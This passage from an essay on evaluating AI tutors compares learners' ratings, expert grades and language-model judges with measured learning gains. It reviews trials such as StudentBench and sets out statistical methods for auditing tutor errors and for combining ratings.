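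This is weaker evidence than the size of the trial suggests. Only 16 students received AI-assisted feedback from a teaching assistant, and they made 22 requests. At a hallucination rate of 9%, only about two of those drafts would have contained a hallucination, which is too few to measure how often the assistants would miss an error. The trial does show that they preferred adding to a draft over cutting it. Experts also rated the assisted feedback as more accurate and helpful than the feedback that assistants wrote alone.

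The praise study gives a better estimate of how AI advice affects a grader. Chen and colleagues asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel whether replies praised a pupil effectively. On some items, the participants also saw a verdict from an AI that was right 80% of the time.

| Share of wrong judgements | Tutors without advice | Tutors with advice | Others without advice | Others with advice |
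|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 52% | 66% | 54% | 76% |
| When the AI was right | 25% | 21% | 22% | 13% |

The items that the AI got wrong were hard for people too, since tutors without advice missed about half of them. Bad advice raised the tutors' error rate by 14 percentage points, and the rate reached 75% when the AI also gave written reasons. The tutors resisted bad advice better than the other participants, but they also rejected more good advice. Across all conditions, the tutors were right 71% of the time and the other participants 75%, while always copying the AI would have scored 80%.

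These results don't show that teachers should copy the AI. A judgement counted as right if it matched that of two senior tutors and a learning scientist, so the tutors' errors include disagreements with other experts. The task also gave tutors little chance to use their expertise. All the participants had just taken a short lesson on praise, and the tutors, whose average age was 22, spent only about seven seconds on each item when they had no advice. Because 65% of the replies were effective, someone who always answered "effective" would have been nearly as accurate as the tutors.

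The results are still a good reason to hide an AI's grade from experts until they have recorded their own. If they see it first, their grades are no longer an independent check on the AI.

### When can a language model grade instead?

A language model can grade thousands of answers that no teacher has time to read. To replace an expert, it should agree with experts about as well as they agree with each other. GPT-4 came close in the praise study, matching the experts' final verdict on 88% of the replies. The published figures imply a kappa of about 0.70, while the two senior tutors had a kappa of 0.76 with each other.

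We can make a similar comparison with Cho and colleagues' data. If another tutor had rated the same 40 replies, we would expect this correlation between that tutor's scores and the average of the six:

expected correlation = √(reliability of one tutor × reliability of the average)

| Criterion | Expected for another tutor | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Caring | 0.56 | 0.87 |
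| Sounding human | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The comparison somewhat favors GPT-4o. Its scores were averages of ten runs, which removes some noise. The expected figures are also probably too low, because differences in severity lower the tutors' reliability but don't affect a correlation. Even so, GPT-4o seems to have ranked these replies about as well as another tutor would have.

Without this adjustment, a language model can look like a better judge than people just because researchers compare its scores with an average. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), people scored 198 AI answers for how technical and how helpful they were. An AI judge's scores correlated with the average of three people's scores at 0.56 for technicality and 0.42 for helpfulness, both higher than the agreement between individual people. The lower correlation for helpfulness suggests that a language model is a less safe substitute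 for people when scoring helpfulness.

A judge can also rank answers well but set the wrong standard. In *ExplainRoute*, the AI judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the teaching assistants' scores but were 0.27 points lower on average. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit of essay grading, had each language model grade every essay several times, for a total of more than 110,000 calls. The models had similar correlations, from 0.47 to 0.56, but differed in how high or low they marked overall, which was the largest effect in the audit. A school that requires an average of 4 out of 5 could therefore pass or fail the same tutor depending on which model did the grading.

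Consistent grades can still be poor. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small models gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. It also cites evidence that language models favour their own text, so using the same model as tutor and judge is risky.

Developers should also test a judge on answers they didn't use to adjust it. Van Mullem and colleagues' judge gave the same score as an expert on 55 of 100 answers and came within one point on 92. But they had refined its instructions using those same answers, so it will probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

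A language model is therefore most useful for ranking versions of a tutor on criteria that experts already agree about. It works poorly when a grade depends on what the learner had tried or wanted, because it is given only the same incomplete transcript as the expert.

If a judge has a known bias, a team can correct its average with a small sample of expert grades. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) illustrates this with a judge that rewards long answers. The experts in the CodeHelp study had the opposite tendency, and gave longer replies lower marks for guidance. In its simplest form, the correction is:

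corrected average = judge's average for all answers + average of (expert's grade − judge's grade) in the sample

Suppose a judge gives 10,000 answers an average score of 4.2. An expert grades a random 100 of them and gives an average of 3.7, while the judge's average for the same 100 is 4.3. The corrected average for all the answers is 4.2 − 0.6 = 3.6. To compare a wordy tutor with a concise one, the team should have the expert grade a sample from each, because the judge's bias towards length will affect their scores differently.

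The correction works even if the judge is badly biased, but any bias in the expert's grades remains in the result. The correction also applies only to the average grade, so the judge's grade for any single answer is as unreliable as before.

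## Does either kind of rating predict learning?

Nobody seems to have tested whether a rating of a single AI tutor answer predicts what the learner can later do alone. Existing studies compare whole tutors, lessons or courses. Learners preferred the teaching that helped them most in some of these studies and teaching that helped them less in others. Few researchers have compared experts' preferences with test results.

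### An hour of tutoring for the GRE

StudentBench comes closest to answering this, because Northcutt and colleagues collected expert judgements, learner ratings and test results for the same AI tutors. They invited about 70,000 students, offered $50 a session and got usable results from 2,383 adults, most aged 18 to 24. After the first of two tests, all students spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes. They were then randomly assigned to spend the hour between the tests typing to an AI tutor, on a video call with a human tutor or watching unrelated videos. The tests covered either quantitative or verbal reasoning, and 86 students did both in separate sessions.

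Former GRE question writers produced two matched tests. About half of the students took them in the opposite order, so a difference in difficulty could not pass for learning. These are the gains after adjustment for differences in starting scores:

| How students spent the hour | Sessions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| With a human tutor | 140 | 14.9 |
| With one of 12 AI tutors | 153 to 179 per tutor | 12.1 to 16.0, depending on the tutor |
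| Watching unrelated videos | 190 | 7.8 |

The video group's 7.8-point gain probably came from reviewing mistakes and getting used to the test, so about half of a tutored student's gain would have happened without tutoring. AI tutoring added about 6 points, or one and a half to two more correct answers out of 27. No group spent the hour practising alone, so some of those 6 points may have come from the practice problems rather than the tutor.

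Over both sections of the test, students gained 0.6 points less with AI tutors than with human ones. Northcutt and colleagues had chosen 4.1 points either way as the limit for equivalence, and the 90% confidence interval for the difference (−2.2 to 1.0) was well within it. They could not establish equivalence for the verbal section alone.

### Experts' preferences and students' disputes

A separate panel of 51 expert GRE tutors made 2,028 paired reviews of the AI tutors' written work. For each review, an expert saw a student's marked pre-test and two lesson plans with practice problems, without knowing which AI had written each plan. The expert then compared the plans on eight criteria, including whether the problems were suitably difficult and whether the answer keys were correct.

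Tutors whose practice problems the experts preferred also drew fewer disputes from students. The rank correlation was 0.77 for both sections together and 0.71 for the quantitative section. In the quantitative section, it rose to 0.90 when only the experts' judgement of accuracy was used, which makes sense because the disputes were also about accuracy.

The verbal section showed no clear link (0.32, p = 0.39). Students there disputed only 120 of 23,694 answered problems, compared with 523 of 21,769 in the quantitative section, so there were few disputes to correlate.

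The agreement is only at the system level, across 11 or 12 tutors, and the disputes were not verified as errors. The experts saw only the problems in the lesson plans, while students could also dispute problems that the tutor wrote later. Still, both groups probably noticed which tutors wrote faulty answer keys.

### Did the tutors that experts preferred teach more?

There was little difference in teaching for the experts to predict. Northcutt and colleagues found no detectable difference in learning gains among the 12 AI tutors (p = 0.755). The average gains range from 12.1 to 16.0 points, but each is uncertain by more than 2 points either way. A rough calculation from the published figures shows how much of the spread is likely to be real:

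reliability of the tutors' gains = (variance of the gains − average squared standard error) ÷ variance of the gains

This gives (1.77 − 1.45) ÷ 1.77, or about 0.18, so more than four fifths of the spread could be noise. Even if a panel knew exactly how well each tutor taught, the expected correlation between its ratings and these gains would be only √0.18, or about 0.43.

The experts especially liked the materials from Anthropic's Opus models. Students of one Opus tutor had the highest average gain of the 12 tutors, at 16.0 points, but students of another had the third lowest, at 12.6. Students of several tutors that ranked low for teaching quality matched the gains of the human tutors' students.

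Northcutt and colleagues also had a program search each conversation for six signs of good teaching, such as asking the student to explain or to attempt a problem early. A tutor's score was the percentage of its conversations that contained each sign, averaged over the six. The human tutors scored 61, lower than any AI tutor, although their students gained 14.9 points. Opus 5 scored 89 and its students gained 12.6 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69 and its students gained 15.4. Across the 12 AI tutors, the rank correlation between this score and learning gain is −0.01.

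That figure doesn't prove that these habits are useless. With only 12 tutors and such noisy gains, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The program looked for particular words and turn lengths, which may work differently for human speech than for typed chat. But several of the six signs resemble criteria in experts' rubrics, and we shouldn't assume that a tutor who scores well on those criteria teaches more.

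Telling the AI tutors to teach in the recommended way had no clear effect on learning either. In an early pilot, students gained an average of 14.3 points when the tutors had short instructions and 8.9 when they had long ones, which told the tutors to ask for an attempt before giving hints and to request explanations. With two later models, students gained about 4 points more under the long instructions. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the later groups took part at different times.

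Practice had a clearer link with learning. In the quantitative section, every ten additional problems that a student got right on the first try were associated with a gain 5.6 points larger. Students got more problems right when they exchanged more messages with the tutor, and they sent more messages when it replied quickly. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that speed helps explain why tutors with low marks for teaching did so well. These are only associations, and students who were learning quickly for other reasons would also have got more problems right. In the verbal section, none of the links was significant.

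In all 2,139 AI sessions, students also rated from 1 to 5 how much the conversation had helped them learn. They gave this rating before the second test, so their scores on that test could not influence it. Northcutt and colleagues published the average rating for each tutor but not the correlation between a student's rating and that student's gain. They have released the study's data, so another researcher may be able to calculate it.

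Even that correlation would cover only an hour's session and a test taken right after it. Students whose tutor teaches shortcuts might score as well on such a test as students who still understand the subject months later.

### Why learning can feel like failing

Students can learn more from one class than from another and still feel that they learned less. Louis Deslauriers and colleagues showed this in an introductory physics experiment at Harvard, reported in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom* (2019). For one topic, some students heard a polished lecture while others worked on the same problems in small groups before the instructor explained them. For the next topic, the students swapped formats. After each class, they said how much they felt they had learned and took a test.

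Students scored about half a standard deviation higher after the active class, but their feeling of learning was lower by about the same amount. (Half a standard deviation would take a student from the middle of a class to about the 69th percentile.) Deslauriers and colleagues think that students mistook the lecture's fluency for their own understanding and took the effort of the active class as a sign that they were learning poorly.

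The same mistake could raise ratings for an AI tutor that explains everything smoothly and lower them for a hint that leaves the student to struggle, even if the student learns more from the hint.

The experiment compared two ways of teaching, so feelings of learning may still be informative within a class. Suppose that students in a lecture rate it 4 out of 5 on average and average 60 on a test, while students in an active class rate it 3 and average 70. Within each class, students who give one point more might still score five marks higher. The ratings would then help to identify who learned most in each class but would rank the two classes in the wrong order.

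Another objection is that the students were used to lectures and had only one active class on each topic, so some of their discomfort may have come from the unfamiliar format. Deslauriers and colleagues recommend that instructors explain early in a course why active learning can feel harder, which suggests they think the feeling can change.

An experiment with AI feedback suggests that effort doesn't have to feel bad. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) recruited 400 adults who could not write an equation for a fencing problem and gave them three similar problems to practise. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation. A second group also read a general explanation, and a third read that explanation plus an AI's account of their mistake. A fourth group chatted with an AI tutor that asked leading questions until they found the equation or ran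 out of turns. Everyone then judged the feedback and took a test without help.

The people who chatted with the tutor practised for 13 minutes, compared with about 7 for the other groups, but they found the session less frustrating than people who read explanations. They also felt better prepared, by 0.52 standard deviations, and scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on harder versions of the practice problems. Here learners gave the better method higher ratings, though its advantage in scores was only just significant (p = 0.048) and did not extend to the other two test questions.

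The ratings were more misleading about explanations. People who received any kind of explanation rated the feedback 0.45 standard deviations more helpful than people who saw only the correct equation, but their test scores were not reliably higher. Because this comparison includes the chat group, it somewhat overstates how much people valued written explanations alone.

This result may differ from the Harvard one because of how the learners' effort ended. The AI tutor led people to a correct equation after 131 of their 206 errors, and those who fixed more errors felt better prepared and scored higher. Learners may feel that they have learned from a struggle if they eventually succeed, but that they have failed if someone else gives them the solution. If so, they will rate a tutor that withholds answers more fairly when its hints lead them to the answer.

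Experts can misjudge such methods too. Asher and colleagues, who study learning, preregistered five predictions and got two right. They correctly expected the chat to take longer and people to rate explanations above answers alone. They wrongly expected the chat to feel more burdensome, the chat not to improve scores, and explanations to improve them.

### What student evaluations of teaching can add

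Universities have asked students to rate their teachers for decades, and researchers have long debated whether students learn more from highly rated ones. Researchers usually test this in courses with many sections, where each section has a different teacher but the same exam, by correlating each section's average rating with its average exam score. In 1981 Peter Cohen combined such studies and reported an average correlation of 0.43, which many universities took as support for the ratings.

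In *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (2017), Bob Uttl, Carmela White and Daniela Wong Gonzalez disputed the earlier average. They found that it depended on small studies with large correlations, and that large studies showed little or no correlation. When they analysed all the available studies, they found no significant relationship between ratings and learning.

Selective publication can produce this pattern. With 10 sections, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant, but with 100 sections 0.20 is enough. If researchers or journals hold back results that aren't significant, the published small studies will mostly report large correlations, even if the true correlation is near zero.

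Defenders of student ratings reply that sections with the same syllabus and exam may differ little in how much the teacher contributes, so even valid ratings would correlate weakly with exam scores. StudentBench has the same difficulty, because its 12 tutors produced such similar gains. Defenders also point out that students can report whether a teacher was clear, organised and available, which matters even if it doesn't raise exam scores. Neither reply shows that higher-rated teachers produce more learning, so a university that uses ratings to identify such teachers still lacks good evidence for doing so.

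Whether ratings predict learning may also depend on when students are tested. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010), Scott Carrell and James West studied the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random. Students of higher-rated professors tended to do better in that professor's course but worse in the follow-on courses. If the same is true of AI tutors, a study that tests students within the hour could find that higher ratings predict more learning, when a test a term later would show the opposite.

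These studies are only an analogy for AI tutors, because a course evaluation covers months with a teacher whom the student knows and who also sets the grade, while a thumbs up is for one answer from a program.

### Trials that measured both opinion and results

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or with only their books and notes. They then took an exam without help.

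During practice, students who used the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than students without AI, and those who used the hint version scored 127% higher. On the exam, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower than students who had practised without AI, and the hint group scored about the same. But the ordinary chatbot group did not think they had learned less, and the hint group thought they had done better on the exam than students without AI.

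Students' opinions matched their results in a physics course at Harvard. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Greg Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor they had designed around established teaching principles with an active class on the same material. Students learned more with the AI tutor, in less time, and said they felt more engaged and motivated. Kestin also worked on the 2019 Harvard experiment, in which students underrated active classes. The same tendency could have helped the AI tutor's ratings here, because it was compared with an active class.

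Students may also feel more confident without doing any better. *Does AI Change How Students Learn?* is an instructor's account of a semester-long comparison between two sections of a course, only one of which could use AI. The AI section reported more confidence, efficiency and engagement, but did no better on supervised exams or in final grades. With only two sections, which met at different times of day, the comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

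*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in research relevant to schools. AI tools can make learning easier and more pleasant while reducing deeper thinking, and they improve work done with their help more reliably than work done without it. But only 20 of the more than 800 papers in the collection gave strong evidence of cause and effect.

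In the Maryland trial, grades were lower in classes with the AI assistant, although few students used it. The university wanted to test the assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that 15 randomly chosen professors out of 30 added it to their classes in autumn 2025. Liu and colleagues followed 2,379 undergraduates. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in those with access to the assistant, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, the difference was 0.29 standard deviations, significant only at the 10% level. The October 2026 abstract of *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* gives only the 0.37 figure for grades.

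In the survey, students who had used the assistant were more likely than other classmates to say they asked their instructors fewer questions and sent them fewer messages. These answers describe study habits, not whether the assistant helped. They are consistent with activity on the course website, where participation in discussions, quizzes and assignments fell by 0.90 standard deviations. About 74% of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work.

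Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts that the assistant caused the lower grades. Only about 15% of the students who had access ever used it, and about 40% of those had only one session. If it harmed only its users, their grades would need to fall by about 2 to 2.5 standard deviations to explain the overall drop, which would move a student from the middle of the class to roughly the bottom 3% or lower. An effect that large is hard to believe when most of them barely used the assistant.

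The official AI assistant might have affected results in another way, such as by encouraging students to use other chatbots or leading instructors to change how they taught. But with only 30 professors, a few strict graders in the AI group could also account for much of the difference. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students instead of answering them, so the trial provides little evidence about that kind of tutoring.

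If the harm was real, the few students who used the assistant could have given it excellent ratings while the class as a whole did worse.

Students' willingness to use a tutor is another sign of their opinion of it, but it doesn't establish whether that opinion predicts learning either. Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, also studied Goblins, a mathematics tutor available to 6,000 middle school students in Arizona. The half who solved at least two problems a week with it had end-of-year scores 0.11 standard deviations higher than those of similar students who used it less. Barshay points out that the more frequent users may simply have been more motivated.

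A Cambridge study may add to this evidence. In December 2026, Cambridge University Press & Assessment announced in *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* that AI teaching was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human teaching. A Xinhua report carried by 东方财富网, *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), gives more detail. Students aged 16 to 18 worked on hard mathematics problems with Khan Academy's AI tutor, a teacher, or a search engine with its AI features switched off. The AI tutor seemed to help students keep trying, but teachers did more to help them master the problems and reduce their stress. The students rated their own effort and stress and the difficulty of the task, not the tutor's answers.

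| Teaching | What learners reported | Results without help |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot (Bastani and colleagues) | Did not think they had learned less | Lower exam scores |
| Hint-giving chatbot (Bastani and colleagues) | Thought they had done better on the exam | No clear difference |
| AI physics tutor (*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*) | More engaged and motivated | Higher test scores |
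| Chat that led people to the answer (Asher and colleagues) | Felt better prepared | Higher scores on similar problems |
| AI allowed for a semester (*Does AI Change How Students Learn?*) | More confident and engaged | No advantage on supervised exams |

In both trials where students' opinions matched their results, researchers had built the tutor to make students work through problems. That may be a coincidence, since the hint-giving chatbot in Turkey also made students do more of the work and they still overestimated its benefit. Learners did not think worse of an AI tool that had helped them in any of these five comparisons, so the more common error was to think too well of one that had not helped.

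### From one answer to what the learner can do later

These trials compare a group's average opinion with its average result. They can't show whether the statistics student who gave a thumbs up to the false definition of a p-value will do worse in the exam than a classmate who gave it a thumbs down. They also don't show whether a hint that an expert passed helps a student fix the next program more than a hint the expert failed.

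To find out whether either kind of rating predicts learning, researchers would need ratings of single answers and, some days later, each learner's attempt at a new problem on the same point without the tutor. They would also have to allow for what the learner already knew. A student who half understands a topic is more likely to make sense of an answer, approve of it and solve the later problem, even if the answer taught them nothing. Researchers could address this by giving students with the same question one of two answers at random, then checking whether the answer with better ratings also leads to better work later. Experts could grade both answers too, to test whether their grades predict the later work.

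Such a study would have to be large. If 60% of learners solved the later problem after an answer they liked and 50% after one they disliked, researchers would need nearly 400 answers of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if the same students rated several answers. The students in Coyne and colleagues' English course disliked only 45 comments in all.

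## How should a disagreement be read, and how can the two ratings be combined?

Teachers and developers have to act when a learner's rating and an expert's grade disagree, even though nobody has tested which better predicts learning. Before looking for a reason for the disagreement, they should ask whether the learner and the expert would each give the same rating again.

### Check for noise first

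People often change their minds about AI answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They were more consistent when they had first called one answer much better (74%) than slightly better (59%). Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. Scores also change. In *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017), a study of recommendation systems, only 35% of users gave the same ratings each time when they rated the same items repeatedly.

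Noise like this can create disagreement between people who think alike. Suppose a student and an expert have the same opinion of every answer, but each clicks the wrong way 10% of the time. They will disagree about 18% of the answers (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). To produce Michigan's 35% disagreement, each would have to click the wrong way about 22% of the time. But then about half of the mismatches would be answers that only the student liked. In Michigan only 11 of the 48 were, so noise can't fully explain the disagreement there.

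A team can measure how inconsistently an expert grades by mixing some answers the expert has already graded into a new batch, with the earlier grades hidden. This works less well with learners, because someone who has since solved the problem no longer judges the answer from the same position. It is better to look for the same complaint from learners about several similar answers before changing the tutor.

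### Four combinations of verdicts

If noise is an unlikely explanation, the combination of verdicts suggests where to look next:

| Who approves | Likely causes | Check | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | The answer is sound and useful, or a fluent error convinced both | Have another expert check the facts in a random few | Leave the answer alone, unless the facts turn out to be wrong |
| Only the learner | The learner believed an error, used the correct part of a flawed answer, or got a solution that the expert wanted withheld | Ask the expert which criterion failed, then look at the learner's next attempt | Correct any error and tell the learner. If everything in the answer was true, treat this as a disagreement about aims |
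| Only the expert | The answer missed the learner's concern, repeated earlier help or gave too little detail | Read the learner's earlier messages and ask what they still need | Give the tutor that information and offer a follow-up answer |
| Neither | The answer is wrong or irrelevant, the question was too vague, or the exercise is faulty | Try the exercise, then put a clearer question to the tutor | Fix whatever is at fault and have a person help the learner |

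The learner approved of the false definition of a p-value, but the lecturer failed it for accuracy, so the team should correct it and look for other students who received it. If the lecturer had instead failed a true answer for giving away the homework solution, the team would have nothing to retract.

The hint about negative numbers has the opposite problem, since only the expert approves of it. Phung and colleagues tried to repair 16 such hints from Michigan by giving the AI more information, such as the student's note about the problem or earlier requests. For the student who was stuck on merging Excel sheets, the new hint asked how the program should handle a file with only one sheet. All 16 new hints met the experts' longer rubric, but no student has rated them, so it is still unclear whether they would have helped.

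When neither the learner nor the expert approves of an answer, the problem may not be the tutor. For example, if an automatic test rejects correct programs, every hint about fixing a bug will disappoint both raters because there is no bug to fix.

### An audit of 10,000 answers

A course team can read single disagreements this way, but it also needs to know how many wrong answers the tutor gives. Suppose that learners have rated 10,000 answers, approving 8,000 and rejecting 2,000. The team picks 200 at random from each group for experts to check:

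| Learner's rating | All answers | Checked by experts | Wrong in the sample | Estimated wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 8,000 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 800 |
| Rejected | 2,000 | 200 | 60 (30%) | 600 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 80 | 1,400 |

The experts found errors in 80 of 400 answers, or 20%, but this overstates the tutor's error rate. Rejected answers make up half of the sample and only a fifth of all answers, so the team has to weight each group by its real share:

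error rate = 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%

The margin of error, at 95% confidence, is

1.96 × √(0.8² × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 200 + 0.2² × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 200) = 3.6 percentage points

so the true rate is probably between about 10% and 18%.

Learners approved 800 of the estimated 1,400 wrong answers. A team that read only the 2,000 rejected answers would find about 600 errors and miss the other 800, so it couldn't work out the total from those answers alone. Rejected answers are still the best place to look for errors to fix, because about 30 in every 100 are wrong, compared with 10 in every 100 approved answers.

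Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies*, give an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Most people with an abnormal scan then have a biopsy, but few with a normal scan do. Among those who had a biopsy, the scan appears to catch 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Correcting for the people without a biopsy lowers this to 57%. In the tutor audit, learners' rejections caught 43% of the errors (600 of 1,400).

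The correction is unreliable if the team checks too few approved answers. In the cancer example, biopsies of 40 people with normal scans found two missed cases. If they had found only one, the corrected figure would have been 87% instead of 77%. If 10% of approved answers are wrong, a team that checks 20 of them has a 12% chance of finding none wrong and concluding that learners caught every error.

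### How a small expert sample corrects many learner ratings

The audit uses a small number of expert grades to correct a large number of learner rejections, each of which we can treat as a claim that the answer is wrong. Survey statisticians have long used this kind of correction, and *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it to predictions from machine learning. A team can also use the paper's formula for an average to correct an AI judge's grades.

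Learners rejected 20% of all answers. They missed errors in 8% of all answers (a tenth of the 80% they approved) and wrongly rejected 14% (seven tenths of the 20% they rejected). The corrected error rate is therefore 20 + 8 − 14 = 14%, as before. As with an AI judge, the correction works even if the learners judge badly.

If learners are poor judges, though, their ratings add very little precision. These are the margins of error for 400 expert grades:

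| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Ignore learner ratings and check 400 answers at random | 3.4 points |
| Check 400 answers at random and correct the learners' 20% | 4.6 points |
| Check 200 approved and 200 rejected answers, then weight | 3.6 points |
| Check 320 approved and 80 rejected answers, then weight | 3.3 points |

Correcting the learners' 20% directly is worse than ignoring their ratings, because they were wrong about 22% of the answers, which adds noise. Adaptive versions of the method reduce this problem by giving inaccurate ratings less weight, but they have to estimate the weight from the expert sample. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed data, one such version helps only if the ratings and the expert grades correlate at more than 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of expert grades. In the audit they correlate at 0.23.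 The threshold is 0.05 with 400 expert grades but 0.24 with 20, so a team with only 20 should probably ignore the learners' ratings. This is a rough guide, because thumbs up and thumbs down are not normally distributed.

Using the ratings only to sort answers into groups avoids the problem. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, recommend this as a starting point, with each group sampled in proportion to its size. They tested it on AI systems' outputs that people had already judged. After they sorted items into ten groups by an AI judge's score, a further correction usually reduced the squared error by only 1 to 5%. They also found that more precise scores for individual systems did not always help to pick the best system.

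Sampling each group in proportion to its share gives the smallest margin of error in the table, but the equal split is better if the team also wants to know how often rejected answers contain an error. The equal split estimates that rate at 30%, plus or minus 6 points, while a sample of only 80 rejected answers gives plus or minus 10 points.

The team may also want to sort answers by subject. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) note in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* that an automatic rater may judge answers to factual questions well and answers to open-ended ones badly, and they correct each group separately. Learners, similarly, probably rate code they can run more accurately than definitions they have to take on trust.

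The example also assumes that learners rated every answer. If they had left another 40,000 answers unrated, those would make up 80% of the total, and experts would have to check a sample of them too.

### Four ways to combine the ratings

Schools often want a single ranking when they choose a tutor. The result depends heavily on how they combine the ratings, as these three invented tutors show. Half of the learners have agreed closely with experts in the past, and their approval appears separately:

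| Tutor | Accurate, according to experts | Approved by all learners | Approved by learners who usually agree with experts | Approved by other learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86% | 84% | 70% | 98% |
| B | 91% | 76% | 74% | 78% |
| C | 97% | 68% | 84% | 52% |

Each of the three can win:

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy and approval equally | 85.0 | 83.5 | 82.5 | A |
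| Require 90% accuracy, then rank by approval | Excluded | 76 | 68 | B |
| Use learner ratings, counting those who usually agree with experts four times | 75.6 | 74.8 | 77.6 | C |
| Report accuracy and approval separately | 86 and 84 | 91 and 76 | 97 and 68 | None |

A weighted average is easy to explain, but it lets high approval make up for errors. Tutor A wins even though 14 of every 100 of its answers are wrong, compared with 3 for tutor C. The weights are also hard to justify, because approval and accuracy have no common unit. If accuracy gets more than about 59% of the weight, C wins instead. No choice of weights makes B the winner, even though some schools might consider it the best compromise.

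An accuracy threshold prevents that trade and lets each group judge what it knows best. Experts decide whether a tutor is accurate enough, and learners then choose among those that are. The choice of threshold needs a reason, since A would win at 85% and C at 95%. Applying the threshold also requires a large sample of expert grades. If experts had graded 200 of B's answers, its 91% would be uncertain by about 4 points, so B's true accuracy might be below 90%. Telling 91% from 90% reliably would take more than 3,000 grades. In close cases, it is sensible to grade more answers before excluding a tutor.

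Reporting the ratings separately leaves the choice to the school and shows what it would give up. Niousha and colleagues argue for this because a tutor can improve on one measure and not on another. The 2025 Berkeley tutor beat the 2024 one on most measures but was no better at making the next step clear (88% of comments, compared with 89%). A combined score would have hidden this. But a school that has to choose one tutor still needs a rule for doing so, and people who see the results before setting the rule may pick whichever one favours the tutor they already like.

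The idea of weighting learners by their past agreement with experts comes from peer grading, in which students grade one another's work. *Improving essay peer grading accuracy in MOOCs using personalized weights* (2024) describes Calibrated Peer Review, where students first grade practice pieces that an instructor has already graded. Grades from the students who come closest to the instructor's scores then count for more.

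This can work very well. *Scaling Success* (Paul, Mantravadi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 122 studies of peer grading. In one system, the correlation between students' and instructors' grades rose from 0.19 to 0.72 after such practice. In another study, however, a method that weighted students by their record beat a plain average on simulated data but not in a real classroom. Paul and colleagues also warn that basing the weights on students' own marks may disadvantage novices and students from less-prepared backgrounds.

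That objection is serious for ratings of an AI tutor. Learners who agree with experts may do so because they already know the subject, and they need the tutor least. Tutor C wins under this rule although it helps barely half of the other learners. The weighting is reasonable if the team wants to find errors, but not if it wants to know whom the tutor helps.

A team without expert grades could give more weight to learners who tend to agree with the others. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) tested a version of this in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, using the fact-checking notes that users write and rate on the social network X. Their method allows for raters' political leanings and gives more weight to raters whose judgements fit the overall pattern. On heavily rated notes, it matched the existing method's accuracy with 26 to 40% fewer ratings. But if most beginners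 believe the same false definition, this weighting would reduce the influence of the few who know the right one.

The threshold rule is usually the best way to choose a tutor, with the separate figures published beside it so that others can see how close the decision was. I would not rely on any formula that treats learners' approval as evidence of accuracy.

### When the learner and the teacher want different things

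No formula can settle a disagreement between a learner who wants the answer and a teacher who wants the learner to practise. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) treats a tutor's policy on giving help as part of what an evaluation measures. A learner may therefore give a good hint a thumbs down because they dislike the policy.

The case for letting teachers decide is that a course should teach students to work alone, and a student with a deadline has reasons to put off learning to do so. In the Turkish trial, students who had practiced with an ordinary chatbot did worse on the exam. *HelpCoach* (2026) reports that students who used the HelpCoach tool, which structures how they ask an AI for help, retained more knowledge than those who used a baseline tool. One participant said it helped with "fighting our urges".

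Many students also say they agree with teachers about this. In a survey of 330 students for *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), only 3% wanted an AI tutor to give them the correct answer directly when they were stuck, and 55% wrote that it should never do so. Students may choose differently, though, when they are actually facing a deadline. The survey also doesn't support every method teachers like. Only 14% wanted the tutor to ask what they did not understand, and 18% wanted more time to think.

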